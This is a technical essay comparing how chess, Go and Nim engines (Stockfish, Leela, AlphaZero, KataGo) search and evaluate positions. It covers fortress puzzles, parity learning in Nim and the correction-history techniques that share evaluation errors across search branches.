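Stockfish also neglected the winning line at first. It probably placed 3.Bc2+ near the end of its move list, because the alternatives keep more material, and it searches late moves less deeply. But each round of search goes deeper, which eventually makes up for the reduction. Once the search proves a forced mate, minimax passes that result to the root, however bad the earlier evaluations were.

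Leela's search concentrates its visits on lines that it evaluates as good. In this position, the evaluation of the correct line gets worse as the search goes deeper, because White sacrifices the knight and then the queen. The evaluation doesn't reflect the value of these sacrifices until the search has found the whole mating sequence.

The two position counts aren't directly comparable, so Maharaj and colleagues converted them using the programs' speeds in a tournament final in March 2021, where Stockfish examined about 1,084 positions for each one Leela examined. By that measure, Leela failed despite using 34 times as much computation as Stockfish.

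*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives another conversion, based on playing strength. In matches of at least 1,000 games, Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions per move to equal Leela with 400, a ratio of about 200. At that ratio, Leela's advantage in the puzzle test would be about sixfold, though the ratio comes from very small searches and may not hold for large ones. With its hand-written evaluator, Stockfish needed about 4.1 million positions per move to reach the same level, so in ordinary play its learned evaluator was worth about a 50-fold increase in search.

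After 1.Nf6+, Leela searched about one-ninetieth as many positions as Stockfish before finding the mate. Maharaj and colleagues count this as a strength, but Leela used about twelve times as much computation by their own conversion, and about twice as much by the conversion based on playing strength.

### Broad search on other positions

Maharaj and colleagues conclude that a broad and efficient search "may still be the most robust approach" to building a chess program, and say this should be tested on a large set of studies. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of breadth, because Stockfish and Leela also have different evaluators and combine values differently.

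A cleaner test is to turn off a program's shortcuts and change nothing else. In the 2018 forum thread *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes*, Peter Martan ran the alpha-beta programs Komodo and Houdini on the original puzzle for three minutes each, and neither solved it. He then switched off Komodo's late-move reductions, and Komodo showed 1.Nf6+ as its main line at depth 7. However, its evaluation was falling, from −0.06 to −0.45, so it may not have found the win.

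In a post that MikeGL (2018) quotes, Martan adds that Komodo and another program, McCain, did better without null-move pruning. This shortcut stops searching a line if a player would still be doing well after skipping a turn. The shortcut can mislead a program when having to move is a disadvantage, which Martan says is common in this puzzle.

Alpha-beta programs vary widely in how they handle the puzzle. Friedel reports that Fritz 16 hadn't found a good move after a few minutes, while one of his readers says Deep Shredder 13 solved it within seconds. Stockfish doesn't search every variation. *Stockfish and a forced-mate problem it cannot solve* (2018) presents a mate in nine moves that Stockfish 8 failed to find. Popeye, a program for problem composers that works through all the variations, solved it in under eight minutes.

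Leela sometimes does better, as it did with the queen sacrifice in the April 2025 fortress game. A forum user in *Why is Stockfish unable to solve this relatively easy study?* gives a winning position that Leela apparently solved and another engine failed to solve at depth 75, as well as one that Leela got wrong. In *Computer Challenge 01*, Karsten Müller (2023) presents an endgame that he says the best engines won't solve even if they run for a very long time.

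A much larger test is available in *Diversifying AI*, whose researchers at Google DeepMind ran several programs on five sets of puzzles. Three sets are particularly hard:

- The Challenge set has 15 puzzles, most of which need several correct moves in a row.
- The Penrose set has 53 positions, including Penrose's own, variations on it, and other fortresses and blocked positions. It tests the value instead of the move. On a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, the program's value after searching must be within 0.25 of the truth.
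- The Hard Talkchess set has 200 puzzles that computer chess enthusiasts collected because engines found them difficult.

The table shows the percentage solved with two and then twenty minutes per move. Crystal, the puzzle-solving version of Stockfish, prunes less aggressively and includes code to detect fortresses. In the last column, AlphaZero also searched for twenty minutes per move.

| Puzzle set | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 | Crystal 4.1 | AlphaZero |
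|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 35 → 47 | 47 → 51 | 52 → 53 | 30 |
| Penrose | 30 → 32 | 42 → 57 | 54 → 58 | 45 |
| Hard Talkchess | 57 → 74 | 80 → 88 | 82 → 88 | 66 |

Stockfish 15 did better than AlphaZero on all three sets, which supports Maharaj and colleagues' single-puzzle result with many more puzzles. But Stockfish 8, an alpha-beta program with a hand-written evaluator, did worse than AlphaZero on the Penrose set, so alpha-beta search alone doesn't explain success on fortresses.

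Ten times as much thinking time raised Stockfish 8's score by 17 points on Hard Talkchess but only 2 on the Penrose set. Longer search evidently helped the old program find hidden moves but hardly helped it recognise fortresses. With more time, Stockfish 15 gained 14 points on the Penrose set.

With two minutes, Crystal scored almost as well on the Penrose set as Stockfish 15 did with twenty. On Hard Talkchess, Crystal led Stockfish 15 by only two points at two minutes. This suggests that Crystal's fortress detection helped more than its broader search, because a broader search should also have helped it find the hidden moves in Hard Talkchess.

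According to the solutions in the paper, 46 of the 53 Penrose positions are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would score 87%. A higher score could therefore partly reflect a general tendency to call positions draws.

### Ten players in one network

The main experiment in *Diversifying AI* tests varied evaluators. The researchers trained a single network to act as ten players, with an extra input that tells it which player it is. Player 0 tries only to win. The other nine also receive a reward for reaching positions that are typical of their own games and unlike those of their most similar teammate. For each position, this reward is

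(1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψ − ψ′)

Here φ describes where the pieces stand, ψ is the average of such descriptions over the player's games, and ψ′ is the same average for the teammate. The product φ · (ψ − ψ′) is large when the pieces stand where this player puts them more often than the teammate does. The distance between the two averages is d, and ℓ is the researchers' target for d. The reward pushes the players apart when d is less than ℓ, is zero when d equals ℓ, and pushes them together when d is greater than ℓ.

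The players developed different habits. Player 3 castles later than the others, and player 5 tends to place a bishop on g2. The researchers also varied which players played each other in training, but no pairing method was clearly better than the others.

Deeper search made the players' choices more alike. Across 3,233 opening positions, they chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 visits and 1.65 with 100,000. The researchers suggest that the differences between players may be tuned to 400 visits, the number used in training.

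To solve a puzzle, every player runs its own search, and a rule then picks one player without access to the solution. The researchers mainly used a rule that finds all players whose value is close to the highest, within a margin based on the exploration bonus in their searches, and picks the one with the lowest value. Picking the player with the highest value would favour overestimates, as minimax does.

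### What the team solved and what the rule picked

The next table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with 100 million visits per player. The Lichess set has 560 puzzles from an online chess site. In the last column, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the ten players solved it, which is the score a perfect rule for choosing among the players could achieve.

| Puzzle set | Single AlphaZero | Player 0 | Player picked by the rule | Any player |
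|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
| Penrose | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| Lichess | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |

On the Challenge and Penrose sets, the rule did no better than player 0 alone, so the team's whole advantage over AlphaZero there came from having one better player. That advantage was about two puzzles on each set, and the researchers had the resources for only one full training run of each system, so chance may explain it.

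On Hard Talkchess, the rule solved about 18 more puzzles than player 0, which is 58% of the improvement a perfect rule would have brought. The rule may work better here because many of these puzzles hide a strong move, so a player that gives a high value has probably found it. In a fortress, the player with the highest value may be the one that most overvalues the extra material.

The last column also shows that all ten players missed the same 45% of the Penrose positions. If each had missed half the positions independently, all ten would have missed only about one position in a thousand. Varied training changed the players' openings and where they put their pieces, but most of them still misjudged the same fortresses.

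### Whether more search for one player closed the gap

The comparison with AlphaZero did not use equal compute. Ten players searched 100 million visits each, while the single AlphaZero searched 100 million in total, the most that memory allowed.

The researchers partly addressed this on the Lichess puzzles with a less thoroughly trained team. They ran player 0's search several times and compared the results with those from the same number of different players. The different players did better at every team size and search budget. This is good evidence that variety helps, although one long search would be a stronger baseline than several short ones that start with the same evaluator.

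Adding players to player 0 helped most at 625 visits, and longer searches reduced the benefit without removing it. With less thoroughly trained networks and a million visits, AlphaZero solved 32% of Hard Talkchess, while a team of five using the selection rule solved 60%. This 28-point gap fell to 12 points at 100 million visits, but the networks tested there had also received more training.

Attempts to reduce computation failed. Choosing a player before the search worked no better than always using player 0, and switching between players within one search also gave poor results. Three ordinary AlphaZero networks, trained separately, did better together than one alone. Separate training therefore produces some useful variety without any special reward, but it requires three times as much training.

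### Training on the puzzle positions

The researchers also looked at AlphaZero's values before and after a search. In one blocked position, White had only a king and pawns, and the network predicted a White win. Search changed this to a draw, which is correct. Penrose's own position is also a draw, but the network predicted a win and search changed this to a loss.

AlphaZero then started half of its training games from the puzzle positions, without access to the solutions. Its score rose from 12% to 76% on the Challenge set and from 4% to 96% on the Penrose set. The 4% is far below the 41% that the paper gives elsewhere for a similarly trained AlphaZero, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. When some training games also started closer to the fifty-move limit, AlphaZero solved the whole Penrose set.

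This improvement carried over only to similar positions. After training on 36 randomly chosen positions from the Penrose set, AlphaZero solved 88% of the other 17. But when the researchers instead held out the 17 positions consisting of Penrose's own and all its variations, it solved only 2. Fifteen of these positions are draws, so the network hadn't learned even the crude rule that blocked positions are usually drawn.

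## Nim and other games decided by parity

In chess and Go, evaluators judge most positions well, and their worst errors occur in particular types of position. In Nim, a network can finish training without learning much about who is winning in any position. Nim has a simple exact solution, so researchers can check every answer the network gives.

### How to solve Nim

Nim starts with several heaps of objects. The players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. It is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available, unlike in chess, where each player can move only their own pieces.

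To find out who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying. A column gives 0 if it contains an even number of 1s, and 1 if it contains an odd number. The result is the nim-sum. With best play, the player to move loses if the nim-sum is zero and wins otherwise. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the sum looks like this:

| Heap | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
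| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum isn't zero, so the player to move can win by making the number of 1s in every column even. Only the heap of 3 has a 1 in the 2s column, so the player takes two objects from it, which changes 011 to 001. The heaps are now 1, 4 and 5, and their nim-sum is zero.

Taking only one object from that heap would lose, because it leaves 2, 4 and 5, and the opponent can take one more to reach 1, 4 and 5. The player to move wins with heaps of 2, 4 and 5 but loses with heaps of 1, 4 and 5, although the two positions differ by a single object.

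The rule works because a move changes only one heap. If every binary column has an even number of 1s, any move makes at least one column odd. If some columns are odd, some move makes them all even again. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who leaves a nim-sum of zero after every turn eventually takes the last object.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is whether a number is odd or even, and a learner that works out only part of a parity calculation gets no closer to the answer. In Nim, suppose a player can see two heaps of up to seven objects, and a third, hidden heap is equally likely to hold any number from zero to seven. Whatever the visible heaps are, exactly one of those eight numbers makes the position lost for the player to move, so seeing the two heaps doesn't help predict who is winning. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, contrast this with chess and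 Go, where seeing most of the board usually allows a reasonable guess.

Self-play adds a second difficulty, because it labels each position with the eventual winner of the game, and the players may have thrown away a win several times before the end. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, gives a simple model of this kind of noise. If each of L later steps independently reverses the outcome with probability ε, the final result matches the correct one with probability

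(1 + (1 − 2ε)^L) / 2

With ε = 0.01 and L = 50, the formula gives about 68%. With ε = 0.2 and L = 16, it gives barely more than 50%, so the labels would be almost useless. Riis offers the formula only as an illustration, since mistakes in a real game may not be independent, and a mistake may not change the winner.

### Training on five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim. The smallest game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added heaps of 11 and 13.

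The network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory. In theory, an LSTM can compute parity exactly. The input represented each object as a 1 if it was still there and a 0 if it was gone, with a marker between heaps.

The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the score for calling every position a win for the player to move.

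| Heaps | Possible positions | First moves available | Visits per move | Value correct | Correct if always "won" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 25 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 36 | 60 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 49 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis compare the accuracy of the network's value estimates with 50%, the score of a coin toss. But few positions have a nim-sum of zero, so always answering "won" would score much higher than 50%. The 90% accuracy on five heaps therefore isn't good evidence on its own that the network had learned the rule.

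The 50% for seven heaps suggests that the network had learned almost nothing about the value of positions. The players alternate and one of them wins, so about half the positions in each self-play game are labelled "lost". A network that can't tell lost positions from won ones will give values near zero, with signs close to random.

The policy prior followed the same pattern. Its highest-probability move was a winning move much more often than a random move was with five heaps, but hardly more often with seven.

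Even a value that is right 90% of the time is a poor guide in Nim, because so few moves win. In the five-heap game, only one of the 25 first moves wins. If the value were wrong about each resulting position independently with probability 0.1, an average of 2.4 of the 24 losing moves would look like wins, and the winning move would be hard to pick out.

The five- and six-heap programs still became stronger against their earlier versions, while the seven-heap program largely stopped improving after about 420 rounds of training. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. A program can become a champion by memorising a good opening and steering later play into positions it knows.

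### Four million visits

Zhou and Riis then ran much larger searches with the trained programs in selected positions. The next table shows the share of visits that went to winning moves. The five- and six-heap positions are from mid-game and have one winning move each. The seven-heap position is the start of the game.

| Visits | Five heaps (1, 3, 5, 5, 9): take 7 from the 9 | Six heaps (1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10): take the whole 10 | Seven heaps: take 7 from the 11 | Seven heaps: take 11 from the 13 |
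|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 4.68% | 1.56% | 1.56% |
| 1,024 | 0.09% | 0.29% | 1.66% | 1.07% |
| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 53.7% | 0.89% | 1.61% |
| 4,194,304 | 0.00021% | 99.1% | 1.15% | 0.65% |

In the six-heap position, a longer search led to the winning move. That move received only about three of the first 1,024 visits, but it had more than half of all visits by the time the total reached 65,536.

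The search failed to find the winning move in the five-heap position. Judging by the percentages, that move received one visit in the first 65,536 and about nine in four million. Zhou and Riis blame the policy prior, which gave 97.4% to taking eight objects from the heap of 9, a losing move. But the value estimate correctly rated that move as lost, which should have directed the search to other moves. The winning move presumably also had a very low prior, and its few visits must have returned poor values.

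The size of the game doesn't explain the difference. In both positions, the winning move leaves 16 objects on the board. The five-heap position can lead to fewer than 2,900 different positions. MCTS made over a thousand times that many visits without finding the winning move, while a program that solved each position once, working back from the empty board, would find it almost immediately.

At the start of the seven-heap game, the network gave all the moves similar priors and values close to zero. After four million visits, the two winning moves in the table had each received less than 2% of the visits, the share an even split among the 49 moves would give. Zhou and Riis list taking seven from the heap of 9 as a third winning move, but that leaves a nim-sum of 4. The winning move from that heap is to take three, and they don't report its share of the visits.

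### How the cost grows with the number of heaps

If the evaluator gives every position a value near zero and the prior is nearly uniform, the search spreads its visits almost evenly. There are about three million ways to play the first four plies of the seven-heap game, so four million visits cover only about those four plies, whereas a game of random moves lasts about 16 plies.

Some visits will reach the end of the game sooner and return a true result. But these results come from lines in which both players moved almost at random, so their average is a poor guide to who wins with best play. The search needs enough visits to find the correct replies near the end and carry their results back to the start.

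Each extra heap lengthens a random game by about three plies. If the search must consider 20 moves at each one, those three plies make the tree 8,000 times larger. The extra heap also adds moves to the earlier plies.

A search that reuses results for positions it has already solved does far less work. In this series of games, adding the k-th heap multiplies the number of positions by 2k, so k heaps have 2^k · k! positions in total. That is about 10 million for eight heaps, 3.7 billion for ten, and 3 × 10^79 for fifty. Even with fifty heaps, finding the nim-sum takes only one pass through the heaps. Zhou and Riis say their method is limited to fewer than ten heaps.

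### Whether the network or the training is at fault

In one of two controls on the five-heap game, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position. The tables reached about 80% accuracy, which was roughly twice the network's score for choosing moves but about the same as its score for evaluating positions. The policy result is good evidence that self-play produced usable training data at this size and that the network failed to make full use of it.

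In the other control, each player owned some of the heaps and could take objects only from those. The best strategy is always to take one object, to avoid running out of moves first. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. That shows the program worked, but the game is a weak comparison for Nim because one simple rule always gives the best move.

The small scale of the experiment may also partly explain the seven-heap result. A search of 100 visits gives each of the 49 first moves about two visits, so the program had very little to learn from its own search. Zhou and Riis say that adjusting the settings hardly helped, but they acknowledge that they didn't test a wide range of networks, input formats and training schedules. They suggest trying networks that ignore the order of the heaps, which makes no difference in Nim.

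### What follows for chess and Go

Zhou and Riis argue that chess programs have a milder form of the same weakness. Their best example is a pawn endgame built to imitate a small game of Nim, in which each side wants the other to run out of safe moves. Parity led Leela's prior to favor a losing pawn move, at 50.4%, over the winning one, at 20.7%. But its value estimate correctly gave the winning move a 90.3% chance of winning, and the search chose that move after only three positions.

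In a second example, Leela missed a forced mate in five moves even after searching a million positions, though the first move had a prior of 16.5%. Nothing in the analysis connects this mate to parity, so it is better evidence that MCTS generally has trouble with hidden combinations.

Leela's strong network hardly ever went wrong in king and pawn against king, even without search, although the result of that endgame often depends on whose turn it is. This suggests that parity is not a serious obstacle in chess. A fuller test would compare many positions of this kind with positions where the win takes equally long but doesn't depend on whose turn it is. If the error rates were the same and fell equally fast with search, that would support the same conclusion.

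Zhou and Riis cite the attacks on KataGo as a related failure to master all legal positions in Go. The resemblance is loose, because KataGo's trouble with cyclic groups has no known link to parity, and training on example attacks largely fixed its vulnerability to those attacks.

They also suggest that their results extend to all impartial games, because the Sprague–Grundy theorem shows that every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap. Riis is more careful in his later work, where he notes that not every impartial game contains a hard parity problem and that in some games just finding the equivalent heap can be very difficult.

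Riis concludes more modestly in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* that impressive performance "alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle". The Nim results support this conclusion well.

### Richer inputs and other networks

Ordinary code could compute the nim-sum and supply it to the network as an input, as KataGo does with ladders. But the programmer must already know that the nim-sum determines who wins.

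Researchers can also build the rule into the network. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network for three heaps of up to seven objects whose weights were calculated directly instead of learned. It never loses from any of the 448 winning positions. At this size, then, a network can represent the rule, and the difficulty is in learning it.

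On larger boards, representing the rule can also become a problem. Riis considers a heap of two objects beside many heaps that hold one object or none. The only winning move is to take both objects from the heap of two if the number of single objects is even, and one if it is odd, so choosing the move means computing a parity. Riis proves that a restricted type of network, with a fixed number of layers and tightly bounded weights, can't do this for boards of every size unless it grows impractically large. Ordinary networks don't meet these restrictions, so the proof doesn't explain the failure at seven heaps.

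Riis then looks for extra information that would make the problem easier. One option is to show the network the previous board as well as the current one. If the previous board had a nim-sum of zero, the network only has to find what changed and cancel it. For example, suppose a player leaves heaps of 3, 5 and 6, whose nim-sum is zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. That changes only the 1s column, so the player can restore the zero by reducing the 3 to 2.

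He tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 objects, using a million examples labelled with all the correct moves. A network that saw only the current board chose a winning move about 8% of the time, compared with roughly 7% for a random legal move. A network that saw both boards reached 54% accuracy after 23 passes through the data and 99.998% after 178. At the 54% stage, almost every remaining error was in the 1s column alone.

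This is a large improvement, but the second board removes most of the difficulty. The method works only if the previous board had a nim-sum of zero, so it can't find the first winning move from an arbitrary position. The network was also trained on perfect labels, and the result comes from a single training run. Riis doesn't claim that self-play would discover the method.

His second option uses search, and it shows how much the usefulness of search depends on what it is designed to find. If both simulated players always take one object, the game lasts as many plies as there are objects, so the first player wins exactly when the total is odd. One simulated game therefore gives the 1s column of the nim-sum. If the players instead take two objects whenever a heap allows it, and otherwise one, the result gives the 2s column once the 1s column is known. Similar rules give the remaining columns.

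With 20 heaps of up to 15 objects, four such games are enough to find the nim-sum and a winning move. They take at most 1,200 simulated moves, although the board has about 10^24 possible positions. Riis trained a network to imitate the four rules, and it correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost, compared with 76.8% when it used only the first rule. The network made many errors with two of the rules, but these errors didn't change any of the final answers. Here search to the end of the game makes up for a missing value with very little computation, but only because Riis designed the simulated play around the known solution.

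A third option is to read the heaps one at a time and keep a running nim-sum. Riis credits the machine learning researcher John Schulman with an early version of this idea and proves that a very simple recurrent network could do it, but he didn't train one. Zhou and Riis's LSTM was a recurrent network and failed with seven heaps, so a suitable design evidently isn't enough. Its input was also harder, because the network had to count the objects in each heap before adding in binary.

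Other games help test how much parity itself matters. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Chomp, an impartial game in which players bite pieces off a rectangular grid and whoever takes the last corner square loses. The standard program played both games strongly but imperfectly. Connect Four isn't impartial, so imperfect play is not by itself a sign of trouble with parity.

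## Programs that correct the evaluator during the search

Ordinary search leaves the evaluator unchanged. When it finds that the evaluator has misjudged a position, the new value affects only the moves that led there. If a similar position comes up in another branch, the evaluator makes the same mistake and the search has to correct it again.

KataGo and Stockfish both apply corrections from one branch of the search to other branches. They compare the evaluator's first value for a position with the value after searching it, then use the difference to adjust the values of similar positions. Unlike retraining, this doesn't change the network's weights.

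### Repeated work in neighbouring branches

In *search algorithm, horizontal communication*, a thread on a Go forum, a KataGo user describes how the search wastes effort. It gives many visits to its top move, then many more to a line that plays a forcing move and its answer before that same move, and it repeats this for each available forcing move. KataGo can now share results between lines that reach exactly the same position, but these positions differ by the stones added in the forcing exchange.

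Older Go programs used rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which credits a move for doing well elsewhere in the tree. One forum member tried it in Leela Zero and found that it slightly improved the value in small searches but spoiled the network's sharp move preferences. Wu replied that the network's judgement is now so much better than these techniques that adding almost any amount of them does harm, because they don't depend on what is on the board. He agreed that the network repeats a lot of work, and expected that any solution would probably give it a larger role in the search.

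The method Wu later found uses simple patterns instead. He admitted when announcing it in *KataGo v1.7.0 is released* that it "loosely sort of" contradicted his earlier view, though he had designed it with that problem in mind. The new method carries over how wrong the network was, rather than how good a move was as in RAVE, so the network still evaluates each new position and the program only adjusts that evaluation.

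### How KataGo spreads a correction

KataGo's method, subtree value bias correction, groups positions by the local pattern of stones around the latest move. For each position, the program measures the gap between the network's value and the value it gets by searching the moves that follow. It then averages the gaps in each group and adjusts the value of every position in that group by part of the average.

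KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lists the default share as 0.45. It also lists a weight exponent of 0.85, which presumably applies to the number of visits. If so, a position with 1,000 visits counts about 355 times as much in the average as one with a single visit.

Suppose Black is choosing between moves A and B, both far from a Black group that White can kill. The same local exchange can follow either move, and it ends with the White stone that dooms the group. The network fails to account for the danger and gives Black 0.9 in both branches, on a scale from −1 to 1. Searching the branch after A lowers the value to −0.5, a change of −1.4. If no other position contributes to the correction, KataGo adds 0.45 × −1.4 = −0.63 to the network's value for the matching position after B, so that position starts at 0.27 instead of 0.9.

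White's exchange now looks much more promising after B, so the search will give it more visits. However, the method corrects values but not the policy prior, so if White's moves have low priors, the search may still take a long time to reach the matching position after B.

KataGo first included the method in version 1.8.0. According to the release notes, it gains an estimated 20 to 50 Elo at several thousand playouts, which corresponds to scoring about 53% to 57% against the same program without it.

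### Stockfish's correction history

Stockfish's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* takes the same basic idea from another chess program, Caissa. The first version grouped positions by pawn structure. When Stockfish finishes searching a position, it compares the result with the static evaluation, the evaluator's value without search. It raises a number stored for that pawn structure if the result is higher and lowers it if the result is lower. Stockfish uses this number to adjust the static evaluation of other positions with the same pawn structure.

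Deeper searches change the stored number more, but no single search can change it by more than half its maximum value. The rule leaves out results where a capture raised the value above beta, presumably because the capture explains the change better than the pawn structure does.

The first version could shift an evaluation by at most 32 of Stockfish's internal units. A formula in Stockfish's 2025 code equates about 356 units with a 50% chance of winning, which the program reports as 1.0. By that measure, the largest possible correction was about 0.09.

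Developers soon tried other ways of grouping positions. *Introduce Material Correction History* (Xu, 2024) added a table for the number of pieces of each kind. *Introduce Various Correction histories* (Xu, 2024) added separate tables for major pieces, for minor pieces, and for everything except pawns. *Introduce Continuation Correction History* (Tutkun, 2024) added one for the last two moves. *Remove major corrhist* (Novák, 2025) dropped the major-piece table after tests showed no significant loss of strength, and the 2025 code has no material table either.

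### A worked example from Stockfish's code

The 2025 code divides a weighted sum of five stored numbers by 131,072. Suppose the tables start empty and White is to move in a blocked position that the evaluator overrates for White. Suppose a search detects the error and produces an update of −256, which the code scales slightly differently for each table.

In a sibling branch, a White rook is on another square, but everything else is the same and White is again to move. The table shows how much of the correction reaches that position:

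| Stored number for | After the update | Weight | Applies to the sibling? | Shift in the sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn structure | −222 | 7,685 | Yes | −13.0 |
| Knights and bishops | −292 | 7,495 | Yes | −16.7 |
| White's pieces other than pawns | −324 | 9,144 | No | 0 |
| Black's pieces other than pawns | −324 | 9,144 | Yes | −22.6 |
| Last two moves | −286 | 6,469 | No | 0 |

The sibling's evaluation falls by about 52 units, or 0.15 on Stockfish's reported scale. The original position's evaluation would fall by 89 units, since all five numbers apply to it. In a branch where only the pawns matched, the evaluation would fall by 13 units.

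Further searches that find the same error can lower the numbers further, until they reach a limit. That limit was 1,024 in the first version. If it hasn't changed, the five numbers together can shift an evaluation by at most 312 units, or about 0.88. An evaluator that gives +3 in a dead draw would therefore still give more than +2 after the largest possible correction.

Stockfish usually resets these tables only before a new game, so a correction it finds on one move can still affect its evaluations several moves later.

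### Gains in Stockfish's tests

Each change had to pass tests against the version without it. Apart from the new tables, developers changed how Stockfish updates and uses the corrections:

- Monroe (2025), in *Corrplexity for futility pruning*, made the size of the correction affect pruning. Stockfish can stop searching a position when its static evaluation is far enough above beta. With this change, the evaluation has to be further above beta in positions where the stored correction is large, since the evaluator has been unreliable there.
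- FauziAkram (2025), in *Tweak Correction History Bonus Asymmetrically*, made the size of an update depend on whether the correction is positive or negative.
- anematode (2025), in *Share correction history between threads*, let the parallel threads of a search use each other's corrections. Until then, each thread had kept its own.

The next table gives results at the longer time limits. The Elo figures are calculated from the wins and losses, and probably overstate the gains a little because the developers stop a test once the result is convincing.

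| Change | Games | Wins | Losses | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn structure (first version) | 97,422 | 24,626 | 24,178 | 1.6 |
| Material | 224,190 | 57,022 | 56,312 | 1.1 |
| Last two moves | 97,470 | 24,892 | 24,447 | 1.6 |
| Less pruning after large corrections | 125,994 | 32,199 | 31,695 | 1.4 |
| Different updates for positive and negative corrections | 243,234 | 62,765 | 62,029 | 1.1 |
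| Sharing between 64 threads | 15,504 | 4,045 | 3,826 | 4.9 |

Most of these gains are tiny, and much smaller than the gain reported for KataGo. The difference doesn't show that KataGo's method is better, because the programs play different games and Stockfish's developers measured each addition separately.

The thread-sharing tests are the best evidence that the tables save repeated work. At the same short time limit, sharing gained about 2 Elo with eight threads and 11 with 256. With more threads, more of them are likely to refute the same errors separately, so each can benefit more from the others' results.

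### The first refutation

Neither method can help until the search has refuted the error at least once. If the network gives Black 0.98 in a position and in every position the search reaches from it, the gap between the network's evaluation and the search result is zero, so there is no correction to spread to other positions.

Chess fortresses are a particularly bad case for correction history. In Hazai's fortress, Rybka's score hardly changed with depth. If Stockfish's scores were equally flat, the search score would barely differ from the static evaluation, and the tables would record almost no error, however large the real one was.

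In Go, finding the first capture of a ring often takes most of the search effort. Suppose it takes a million visits, and Black has 50 plausible moves elsewhere that all fail to save the ring. A search that had to find the capture separately after each move would need 50 million visits. A search that shared the result perfectly across those moves would still need the first million. Sharing couldn't help at all if a billion visits weren't enough to find the capture once.

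Sharing corrections between branches might still speed up the search before it has fully refuted the error. If these corrections halved the amount by which a correct move seems worse than the favourite, the search would first try that move after a quarter as many visits. But the other branches must already contain some evidence that the favourite is overrated.

A person can also help the program find the first refutation. KataGo version 1.16.4 added an experimental evaluation cache for game analysis. If the user plays into a variation and KataGo finds a good move it had been blind to, the cache keeps that result. When the user steps back to an earlier position, the search is much more likely to find the move there too. The feature is off by default, and the release notes don't give a success rate. The cache avoids the long wait for the search to try an unlikely first move, but only if the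 user knows which variation to explore.

### Whether the groups match the blind spot

Once the search has refuted an error, the program has to correct the other misjudged positions without making good evaluations worse. Suppose the network overrates half the positions in a group that KataGo corrects together by 0.8 and judges the rest correctly. If the search has measured all the gaps accurately, the average gap is −0.4, and KataGo lowers every evaluation in the group by 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. The overrated positions are now 0.62 too high and the others 0.18 too low, so the average size of the error stays at 0.4. If the network had overrated the whole group by 0.8, the correction would have cut the average error from 0.8 to 0.44.

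KataGo has already had a problem of this kind. A pass adds no stone, so there is no local pattern to distinguish one position from another, and the correction could let unrelated evaluations affect each other. Version 1.16.4 stopped applying the correction after passes.

Local patterns also identify cyclic groups imperfectly. A ring can stretch across much of the board, and the stones around the latest move don't show whether it is closed. This may matter less within a single search, because most positions in the tree contain the same ring. But if Black saves the ring with a move elsewhere, White can still play the same local moves, and KataGo will lower Black's value even though the capture no longer works. Searching those positions further should fix this, but at first the correction would make the saving move look worse than it is.

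Pawn structure suits fortresses much better, because fortresses often depend on locked pawns. Close to the fifty-move limit, a search can reach the draw, and Stockfish could then lower its evaluation of other positions with the same pawns. But the stronger side may still change the structure, as with the rook sacrifice that Stockfish 17.1 planned in the April 2025 fortress. Once a pawn has been captured, the correction for the old structure no longer applies. Correcting the positions inside the fortress could even make such a sacrifice look better by comparison.

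The published gains for both programs are in overall playing strength, so they don't show whether the methods help with cyclic groups or fortresses. The failures described earlier give some indirect evidence. KataGo added its correction in 2021, so the 2022 version that kept losing to the ring attack was presumably using it. Stockfish 17.1 had correction history when it misjudged the April 2025 fortress. The corrections evidently weren't enough in either case, though both programs might have done worse without them.

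A direct test would be easy to run on KataGo, because users can change the share of the correction. Researchers could search the same ring positions with the share set to 0 and to 0.45, and compare how many visits KataGo needs to find the saving move.
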